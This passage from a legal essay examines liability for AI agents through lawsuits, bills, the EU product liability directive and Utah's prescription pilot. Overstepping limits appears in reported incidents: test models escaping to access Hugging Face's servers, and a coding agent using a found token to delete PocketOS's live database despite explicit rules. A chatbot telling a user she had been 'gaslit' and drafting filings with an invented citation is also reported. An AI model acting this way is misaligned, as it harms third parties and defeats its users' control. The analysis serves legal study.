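On 29 September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion broke the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that LASST is asking for an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computer systems without permission, and is not seeking money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. When Liu's report appeared on 1 October, the case had not moved beyond the complaint and OpenAI's response in the press.

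The California law suits these facts somewhat better than the CFAA because it covers causing a computer to be accessed as well as accessing it. OpenAI's test caused the access in the everyday sense. But the person must act "knowingly" and without permission, so LASST would face much the same problem as a federal prosecutor. California's AB 316 bars the defense that an AI acted autonomously, but LASST would still have to prove what OpenAI knew.

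LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue. The computer-access law gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and Hugging Face, not LASST, owned the servers. Courts are also often reluctant to issue an order that only tells a defendant to obey the law. If LASST did get its injunction, OpenAI could face contempt penalties after another intrusion and would find it much harder to claim that nobody had foreseen the risk.

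### Paul Ohm's testimony

The day after LASST filed its suit, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the main legal testimony. He saw a place for criminal law, but said hacking laws could be limited in some cases because they require proof of intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human offenders in mind (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). He suggested that companies could already be liable in civil court under negligence, product liability, and unfair or deceptive practices law. He called the old judge-made law "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations.

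Ohm still wanted Congress to act, because he expected "a lot of confusing case law" otherwise. Liu reports that Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability where an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Such a rule would apply to an agent that shut down a hospital, but it might not apply to the July intrusion, which injured nobody. Hugging Face matters to people who build AI, but it is not obviously critical infrastructure like a power grid or a water utility.

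### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, wants to amend the CFAA. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that they had introduced it. The bill has not become law.

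*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, has the most detailed summary of the bill, which would impose criminal and civil liability on developers and operators of agents. Developers would be liable if they failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators, who run the agents, would be liable if they knew that an agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both groups, including for conspiracies and attempts. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

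Roll Call instead describes the test for operators as reckless deployment. If an operator must know what the agent will do, OpenAI would probably escape liability as an operator, since nothing it has published suggests that anyone expected an attack on Hugging Face. If reckless deployment is enough, prosecutors could argue that staff who knew about the May sighting took an unjustifiable risk by continuing. Recklessness also describes a person's decision better than an agent's behaviour.

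The developer rule would change the July case more. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, the lowest of the four mental states, and the rule applies it only to the agent's capabilities. Nobody would have to prove that OpenAI intended, or even foresaw, the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI plainly knew that its models might be able to hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The argument would be almost entirely about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

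OpenAI would have a real defence. It had denied the models direct internet access, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw. Its security team had also closed one route and rebuilt the system before testing resumed. But the company had left its usual safeguards off, and the warning from late May had not reached the people who needed it. A jury could decide for either side. Under the present CFAA, a case against OpenAI would probably fail for lack of intent before a jury considered any of this.

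Anthropic might do worse under the bill than OpenAI, even though its staff seem to have had less reason to expect an intrusion. Anthropic knew it was testing hacking ability, and its models could reach the internet without exploiting an unknown flaw because the connection was already open. Checking that a test is offline seems like a fairly basic precaution.

In criminal cases, all this applies only to future intrusions, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after the act.

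The bill's weakness is that almost any developer of a leading model now knows, or should know, that the model can hack. The knowledge requirement would therefore exclude hardly any of them, and a criminal conviction could depend on a jury's view of "reasonable safeguards" in a field where good practice is still changing. That question is harder for open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own hardware, because users can remove their safety limits, as 葉 notes. If a developer releases such a model with sensible safeguards and a stranger removes them, a court would have to decide whether safeguards that anyone could remove were ever reasonable.

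## Product liability: treating the agent's conduct as a defect

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove what anyone intended. When an AI agent does damage, a court can therefore focus on whether the agent was as safe as it should have been. It can avoid the hardest questions in the hospital and hacking cases, which are whose act the damage was and who at the company knew about it. Judging the agent's safety can still be difficult, because the same agent may handle a task well nine times and badly the tenth.

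### Three kinds of defect

US law distinguishes between manufacturing, design and warning defects. Many courts take their definitions from the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. The standard example is a soda bottle that explodes because of a flaw in the glass, when thousands of others from the same factory are fine. This test is hard to apply to an AI system. Customers share the same model, but it usually picks its words partly at random, so its behaviour varies from run to run. A claimant could argue that a run in which an agent deleted a database was defective, like the flawed bottle, since the developer never wanted that to happen. The developer would reply that the run came from exactly the model it meant to ship, so any tendency to fail is part of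 the design.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The argument is strongest if the developer had a standard for its data and some of the data fell short of it. If the developer meant to use the data but chose poorly, the problem looks more like a design defect.

A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. This test suits agents better, because a court can look at how often an agent fails without explaining why it failed on one occasion. Suppose a coding agent destroys something important in one task out of 10,000, at an average cost of $20,000. The expected loss is $2 a task. If asking the user before every irreversible command would prevent 90% of these losses, it would save $1.80 a task.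 If it cost 20 cents a task in lost time, an agent without it would probably be defective. If it cost $3 a task, leaving it out would be easier to defend.

Such figures have to come from testing. A claimant's expert could run the agent thousands of times on the same task, but only if the developer still has the version that failed, with the same instructions and tools. Some states also consider whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That standard requires fewer figures, but consumers may not yet have clear expectations of agents.

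A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives a user very little warning that an agent might delete live data. Warnings are also less useful when the person at risk never sees them. The timber supplier in the workshop example had no reason to read the agent's terms of use. When an agent operates another company's software, the agent may be the only reader of a warning written for a human engineer.

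### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Directives bind states, so an injured person normally could not enforce it directly against a company in a country that missed the deadline. Courts there would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

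The Directive uses one general test instead of the three American categories. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Software is a product under the Directive, even if customers only use it over the internet. AI developers are manufacturers, and so is a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product. In the workshop example, the bookkeeping-software company would probably be the agent's manufacturer and the lab would be the manufacturer of a component, the model. If the model was defective, a claimant could recover the full amount from either company. The Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

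The Directive does not treat information as a product, so there is some doubt about whether it covers a chatbot that only gives dangerous advice. It more clearly covers an agent that deletes files or runs a machine, because the agent's operation causes the damage.

Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if a defect arose after they released the product. The new EU Directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, as the makers of nearly all commercial agents can. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that results.

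A better defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. What the manufacturer's own staff knew is irrelevant. Published experiments in which agents invent facts or ignore instructions would therefore count heavily against this defence, although they do little to prove recklessness in a criminal case. Member states may remove the defence, subject to conditions.

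### Proving a defect in Lyon

Suppose in 2027 a woman in Lyon asks a newly released agent to sort her family photographs, and it deletes half of them. She doesn't know how the agent works. Under the Directive, she must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and session records, in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets.

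The court must presume that the agent was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

Deleting photographs when asked to sort them is probably an obvious malfunction. If the malfunction were less obvious, the teacher could argue that the technology made a defect excessively difficult to prove. She would then have to show only that a defect was likely, without explaining how the AI works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the teacher had told the agent to delete duplicates and approved the list.

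According to the preamble, a court could also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Legislators were probably thinking of products like pacemakers. But all copies of one version of an agent are more alike than any two pacemakers, so one well-documented case might help many later claimants.

The teacher can recover the cost of restoring her photographs. If she has a free backup, the deletion caused her no material loss. Compensation for her distress depends on French law.

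The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. Purely economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. The timber supplier that lowered its price and the older workers whose hours the workshop's agent cut would therefore get no compensation under the Directive.

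### Product or service in the United States

An American claimant may first have to prove that the agent is a product. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible property, or something else that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way, and it excludes services. Software has features of both products and services, and a customer who pays monthly for an agent on someone else's servers seems to be buying something closer to a service.

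Courts have been especially reluctant to treat information as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), another federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim over a risk score that New Jersey used to decide whom to release before trial.

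Garcia v. Character Technologies went further towards treating AI as a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defectively designed. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of a federal district court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expression within it. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

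Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The decision is one trial judge's view of what the complaint alleged, and other courts need not follow it.

Conway's distinction should help claimants when an agent takes an action, because deleting a database does not express an idea. It would help less with the workshop's false email, which caused harm through its words. The supplier would have to base its claim on a feature of the system, such as the missing approval step, and would still face the problem that it lost only money.

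### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim for AI, but it has not become law. Their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system as software that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, which is broad enough to cover almost any agent. If the bill became law, the argument over whether an agent is a product or a service would matter much less.

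According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a claimant could prove a defect under the bill by showing that there was a reasonable alternative design or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. A court could also infer a defect from an event that ordinarily results from one, as long as the event was not solely due to other causes. That would help a claimant when an agent did something absurd and nobody can reconstruct why. The developer would be liable for unreasonably dangerous or defective products even if it had exercised "all possible care".

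A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and then try to recover the money from that developer. If a solvent developer was already before the court, the judge would dismiss an otherwise blameless deployer. Holding deployers liable in a developer's place seems a sensible way to protect victims of foreign or short-lived AI companies, though a small business could have to pay for a defect it had no way to find.

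The bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after its enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. It would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The founder, Jer Crane, was using the AI coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a test area separate from the live system.

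SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* sets out the steps, which took nine seconds in all. The agent found that a credential did not match and looked for its own way to fix the problem. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a kind of password for programs, which happened to give full control over PocketOS's account with its hosting company, Railway. The agent used the token to send Railway a command that deleted the storage volume holding the live database and its backups.

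In a post reproduced by Readwise, Crane wrote that his most recent recoverable backup was three months old. He added that he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete live data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later recovered the data.

A claimant could look for a defect in three companies' products. Cursor's tool let the agent run an irreversible command without asking anyone. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Anthropic's model broke safety rules PocketOS had explicitly given it. Brinsa adds that the agent never exceeded its access, which makes the design of that access at least as important as the model's behaviour.

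Railway's part may be the easiest to prove. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, Railway explained that users could undo a deletion through its website for 48 hours, while the same deletion through its API took effect at once. The company has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. US federal courts do not normally let a claimant use a later repair to prove an earlier defect, but the website's delay existed before the accident, so it is good evidence that Railway had a safer design available.

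Railway could reply that it had warned its customers. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, another customer asked for a backup from before 13 April. An employee answered that the API command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and quoted the documentation. The exchange helps Railway against a failure-to-warn claim but weakens its defence of the design, because it suggests that staff knew customers were losing data this way.

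The table shows who could recover compensation if the same accident had involved products released in 2027, because the Directive does not cover an accident in April 2026. The last row adds the Lyon teacher for comparison.

| Claimant | Loss | Under the Directive | Under US tort law |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Its data, until Railway recovered it, and 30 hours of business | Nothing | Possibly something, if a court treats the data as damaged property |
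| A car-rental business | Bookings it could not find or take | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| A traveller with no car waiting | The cost of a taxi | Nothing | Probably nothing from the AI companies |
| The teacher in Lyon | Family photographs | The cost of recovering them | Uncertain, for the same reason as PocketOS |

PocketOS has no claim under the Directive, both because it is a company and because it used the data for work. A self-employed person running a rental business would qualify as an individual, but would still have no claim for data used for work. The traveller is also an individual, but cannot recover the cost of a taxi because it is a purely economic loss.

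American law has no general exclusion for businesses, but it has an economic-loss rule. A claimant usually cannot recover lost money through product liability or negligence without an injury or damage to property other than the product itself. Courts expect businesses to deal with that risk in their contracts. In Robins Dry Dock v. Flint (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court held that the company could not recover from the dock because the company owned none of the damaged property. The rental businesses are in much the same position if the database belonged to PocketOS.

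PocketOS has a better argument, since it lost its own data. US courts disagree about whether data counts as property in product liability claims. If it does, the agent destroyed something separate from the product, much as a faulty heater burns down a house. If it doesn't, PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts with Cursor and Railway, which may cap damages. PocketOS also has less to claim for because the data was recovered. Either way, a defendant could argue that PocketOS was partly at fault for leaving the token where the agent could find it. California's AB 316 does not bar that defence.

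The AI LEAD Act might not solve this problem, because PocketOS, as a business, may be unable to sue under it. The Act refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the sponsors' summary describes a right to sue for individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general.

### Yao's interaction-based framework

Product liability focuses on the product, but many accidents involving agents also depend on what the user asked for. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a framework that starts with the relationship between the user's plan and the agent's steps. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared plans. Yao claims only that users tend to treat AI agents as if they shared plans with people, not that the agents actually do.

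Under the framework, a court would look at the step that caused the harm and ask which kind of interaction produced it:

- **Tool use:** the user controls each step, and ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply.
- **Delegation:** the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods.
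- **Advice:** the user carries out what the AI recommends. The court would apply rules on professional malpractice and misleading statements, and ask whether the system had shown how uncertain it was.
- **Drift:** the agent replaces the user's goal with another. Yao compares this to an employee on a "frolic", a personal errand for which the employer is not liable, and would hold the developer strictly liable.

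In one of Yao's examples of delegation, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman said he could not pay, but eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure payment. Responsibility may then fall on the companies that let the agent commit him to it without a spending cap or confirmation step.

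PocketOS is also a case of delegation under Yao's test. The agent was still trying to finish its task when it deleted the volume, so it had not adopted a new goal. But it took an irreversible step without the confirmation Yao would require. The analysis would therefore cover Cursor's missing confirmation step and how much access PocketOS had knowingly granted.

A client can usually avoid liability for a contractor's methods because the victim can sue the contractor. The comparison with AI agents is incomplete because an agent has no money. Yao therefore moves the liability to the developer or deployer. That may well be good policy, but the contractor rule does not require it. The rule on frolics does not require it for drift either, because it releases the employer without making anyone else strictly liable. Yao's claim against the developer amounts to a design-defect claim that the agent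 lacked a mechanism to check whether it was still pursuing the user's goal. Under the 1998 Restatement, the claimant would have to show that such a mechanism was a reasonable alternative.

Sorting cases this way also depends on a reliable record. After the deletion, the PocketOS agent wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken. This shows that the agent could state the rules when asked, but it is weak evidence of why it broke them, because a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything.

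### Negligence, defect and strict liability

Under each of the three main approaches to civil liability, a court would look at different evidence about the same accident. In a negligence case over the PocketOS deletion, the court would ask what Cursor's staff did to prevent such deletions. In a design-defect case, it would ask whether the tool should have had a confirmation step, regardless of what the staff did. These two tests often give the same result, since a reasonable alternative design is usually one that a careful company would have chosen. Under full strict liability, PocketOS would only have to show that the agent caused the loss.

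Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties. Under negligence, victims bear the cost of accidents that happen even when everyone is careful. US courts already make an exception for abnormally dangerous activities. For example, a company that blasts rock must pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it did everything right.

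The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would extend this exception to the most powerful AI models. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure; or
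- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. It would exempt deployers and users and bar developers from passing the cost on to them by contract. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

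Neither the PocketOS deletion nor the intrusion into Hugging Face would come close to these thresholds. Claimants would still need the existing rules for ordinary accidents.

### The case against strict liability

Herbosch doubts that AI needs a new liability regime. He argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that courts have dealt with similar problems before. Judges in medical malpractice cases, for example, often have to decide whether a treatment caused an injury when the patient might not have recovered anyway. He accepts that highly complex and opaque systems raise distinct difficulties, but would address them with targeted changes to existing law. The Directive's presumptions are arguably changes of this kind, since they help claimants prove a defect but still require one. They also weaken the institute's argument from secrecy, because a developer that hides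 its evidence can lose the case for that reason alone.

A second objection is that strict liability may lead a developer to withdraw a product that does more good than harm. The developer pays for all the harm its agent causes but cannot charge for all the benefits. If an agent helps a hospital catch infections early, for example, patients' families and other hospitals gain too. Negligence causes less of this problem because a careful developer is not liable.

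The comparison with blasting is also imperfect. Courts usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care, and people now use AI for ordinary tasks such as homework and tax returns. The model bill partly addresses this by covering only catastrophes and only the developers of the largest models. But a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer is worth, and once a judgment would bankrupt a company, the possibility of a larger one gives it no further reason to be careful. Rules that require precautions in advance do not depend on the company's ability to pay afterwards.

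The institute's best reply is that courts don't yet know what reasonable care looks like for the most powerful models, and a strict rule lets them compensate victims without settling that question. This argument is fairly persuasive for a catastrophe whose victims never dealt with the developer and couldn't protect themselves. It is much less persuasive for PocketOS, where Crane could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, Cursor could have required confirmation, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. If the model's developer had to pay for every such loss, those three would have less reason to take precautions that were probably cheaper than anything the developer could do.

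## Professional licences when software does the licensed work

Liability rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong, while licensing rules apply earlier, by reserving certain work for people a regulator has approved. Someone who treats patients without a licence breaks the law even if the treatment works, so a regulator doesn't have to prove a defect or a loss, and usually doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. But regulators designed licences for individuals who train, take exams and can lose their careers.

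### The parts of a licence

A typical professional licence has five parts. The applicant must pass an entry examination, usually after years of training and a character check. The licence defines a scope of practice, which is the set of tasks its holder may perform. The holder has continuing duties, such as keeping records and protecting confidential information. Many professionals must also carry insurance. A regulator can discipline licence holders and, in the worst cases, revoke their licences.

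| Part | Can it apply to an AI agent? | Can it apply to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry examination | Partly: a model can take a test, but the result covers only that version | No, though a regulator can check the company's staff, finances and safety plan |
| Scope of practice | Yes: software can block any drug or task that is not on a list | Yes, as a condition of its permission |
| Continuing duties | Partly: the agent can keep records, and a regulator can retest it | Yes, including audits and incident reports |
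| Insurance | No, because it has no money or legal liability | Yes |
| Discipline | Only by switching it off, which protects later clients but punishes nobody | Yes, through fines or loss of permission |

Licensing exams are less useful for assessing software than for assessing people. A bar exam tests a small sample of what lawyers need, on the assumption that anyone who passes also has ordinary abilities, such as noticing that a case does not exist. That assumption is unsafe for a model, which can pass the exam and still invent a case.

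Neither an agent nor the company that sells it faces the personal risk that a licensed professional does. A surgeon who loses her licence loses her livelihood, and she knows this whenever she operates. An agent has no livelihood, and a company that loses permission for one product can usually keep selling others.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest in letting software do licensed medical work. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The first company in Utah's programme was Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant. The terms of its participation are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement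 Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed, despite the word "Draft" in the title.

Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients first prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It must also do so whenever the patient asks.

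Human review was to shrink in three phases. A doctor would check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, then each renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it did, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the office must approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list of roughly 190.

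Doctronic must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has a malpractice policy covering the AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, thinks it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. "The courts have not worked that out," she said.

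A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, and the office says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the contract, in which the state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct if the doctor was only the named prescriber on a renewal and did not deal with the patient. An injured patient could still sue. But once doctors stop checking renewals in advance, the named prescriber may be someone who never saw the prescription and whose licence is not at risk.

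Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results, all from the phase in which doctors checked everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually approved the renewal, so at least one doctor approved 97 per cent of the AI's renewal recommendations. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases, and doctors considered 31 per cent of those escalations overly cautious.

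The 97 per cent figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one of two doctors objected. The 91 per cent figure better indicates what would happen without review. Roughly one recommended renewal in eleven would go out even though a doctor would have asked for something more. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic also advertises a 99.2 per cent match with clinicians, but according to its proposal to the state, that number comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals.

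About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who deliberately try to trick it.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state continued the pilot and set up a working group with the board.

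Mello also warned of scope creep, in which approval for one modest use quickly leads to larger ones. The programme has since expanded largely in this way. A second company, Legion Health, may renew some psychiatric drugs, but its system must hand over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Another, Nolla Health, may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

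### Bans on AI therapy and clinical titles

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar law that year. Utah, by contrast, allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits how they may use personal information.

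A ban of this kind applies regardless of what the software intended, and it explicitly covers the company that offers the service. Deciding what counts as therapy is difficult. An app that advertises "AI counselling" is an easy case, but a general chatbot that spends an hour talking to a grieving widower is much harder to classify, especially if its maker never mentioned mental health.

Title laws avoid some of this difficulty by regulating the titles software uses. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI systems from using terms or letters that imply a health care licence, such as "Dr" or "RN", and the professional boards can act against the developer or deployer. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that New York legislators have advanced a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. A saved conversation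 is usually enough to prove a violation. But title laws do not prevent bad advice from a chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with an exception for people who represent themselves. Doing legal work for somebody else without a licence is called unauthorised practice. In March 2026, in a federal court in Chicago, the insurer Nippon Life accused OpenAI of unauthorised practice.

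The allegations concern Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts that she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening the case, and he told her that the release she had signed prevented it. She gave ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it agreed that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, and then 20 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to start another lawsuit. The filings contained at least one invented citation.

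Nippon Life's complaint (2026) also alleges interference with the settlement contract and abuse of the legal process. The company is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In the complaint, as quoted by PYMNTS, it points out that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam but "has not been admitted to practice law" anywhere in the United States.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)), and that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse the chatbot (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)). It adds that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge and intent required for interference or for aiding an abuse of process. Nippon replies that the relevant intent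 is OpenAI's, and that OpenAI showed it in how it trained the model. Nippon cites Gervais and Nay's experiments on persistence and OpenAI's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on their goal. As of 9 October, the judge had not ruled on the motion.

The argument about intent matters less for unauthorised practice than for the other claims, because an unlicensed adviser generally breaks the rule even if he doesn't know his advice is bad. The harder question is who did the legal work. If ChatGPT is a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's shopping assistant, then Dela Torre did the work herself, which the law allows. Kalish observes that a friend who gave her the same help would plainly have broken the law. If the judge accepts the tool argument, a company could lawfully sell help that would be illegal for a friend to give for free.

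Nippon's choice of statute may also hurt its case. Kalish thinks the obvious fit is a 1917 Illinois law that forbids corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon sued under an older act written for unlicensed individuals. A dismissal for that reason would leave the main question open.

In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from a user's answers, was practising law. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that carried a clear statement that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. ChatGPT allegedly went further than filling in forms by encouraging a client to reject her lawyer's advice. An agent could also file the motions itself. In federal court, a person without a lawyer must personally sign each filing, so that person would remain answerable for it, perhaps without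 having read it.

### Registered investment advisers

Financial regulation has fewer of these problems because it has long allowed companies to be the licensed party. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any person, including a company, whose business is giving advice about securities for pay. The company registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state and discloses its fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary record. It takes no exam, though states generally require the individuals who advise clients on its behalf to pass one.

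Automated services, often called robo-advisers, fall under this system and need no special licence. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that a registered robo-adviser owes its clients the same fiduciary duty as any other adviser. It must ask enough questions to give suitable advice, explain how its algorithm works and what its limitations are, and test the software. Since 2025, a company that registers with the SEC through the special route for internet advisers has had to advise all its clients through a working interactive website.

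The SEC enforced this duty against Wealthfront in 2018. The company had told clients that its software would watch for wash sales, which are trades that can cancel a tax benefit. The software didn't, and wash sales occurred in at least 31 per cent of the accounts using the company's tax strategy. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. One of the act's main antifraud provisions requires only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that any employee meant to mislead clients.

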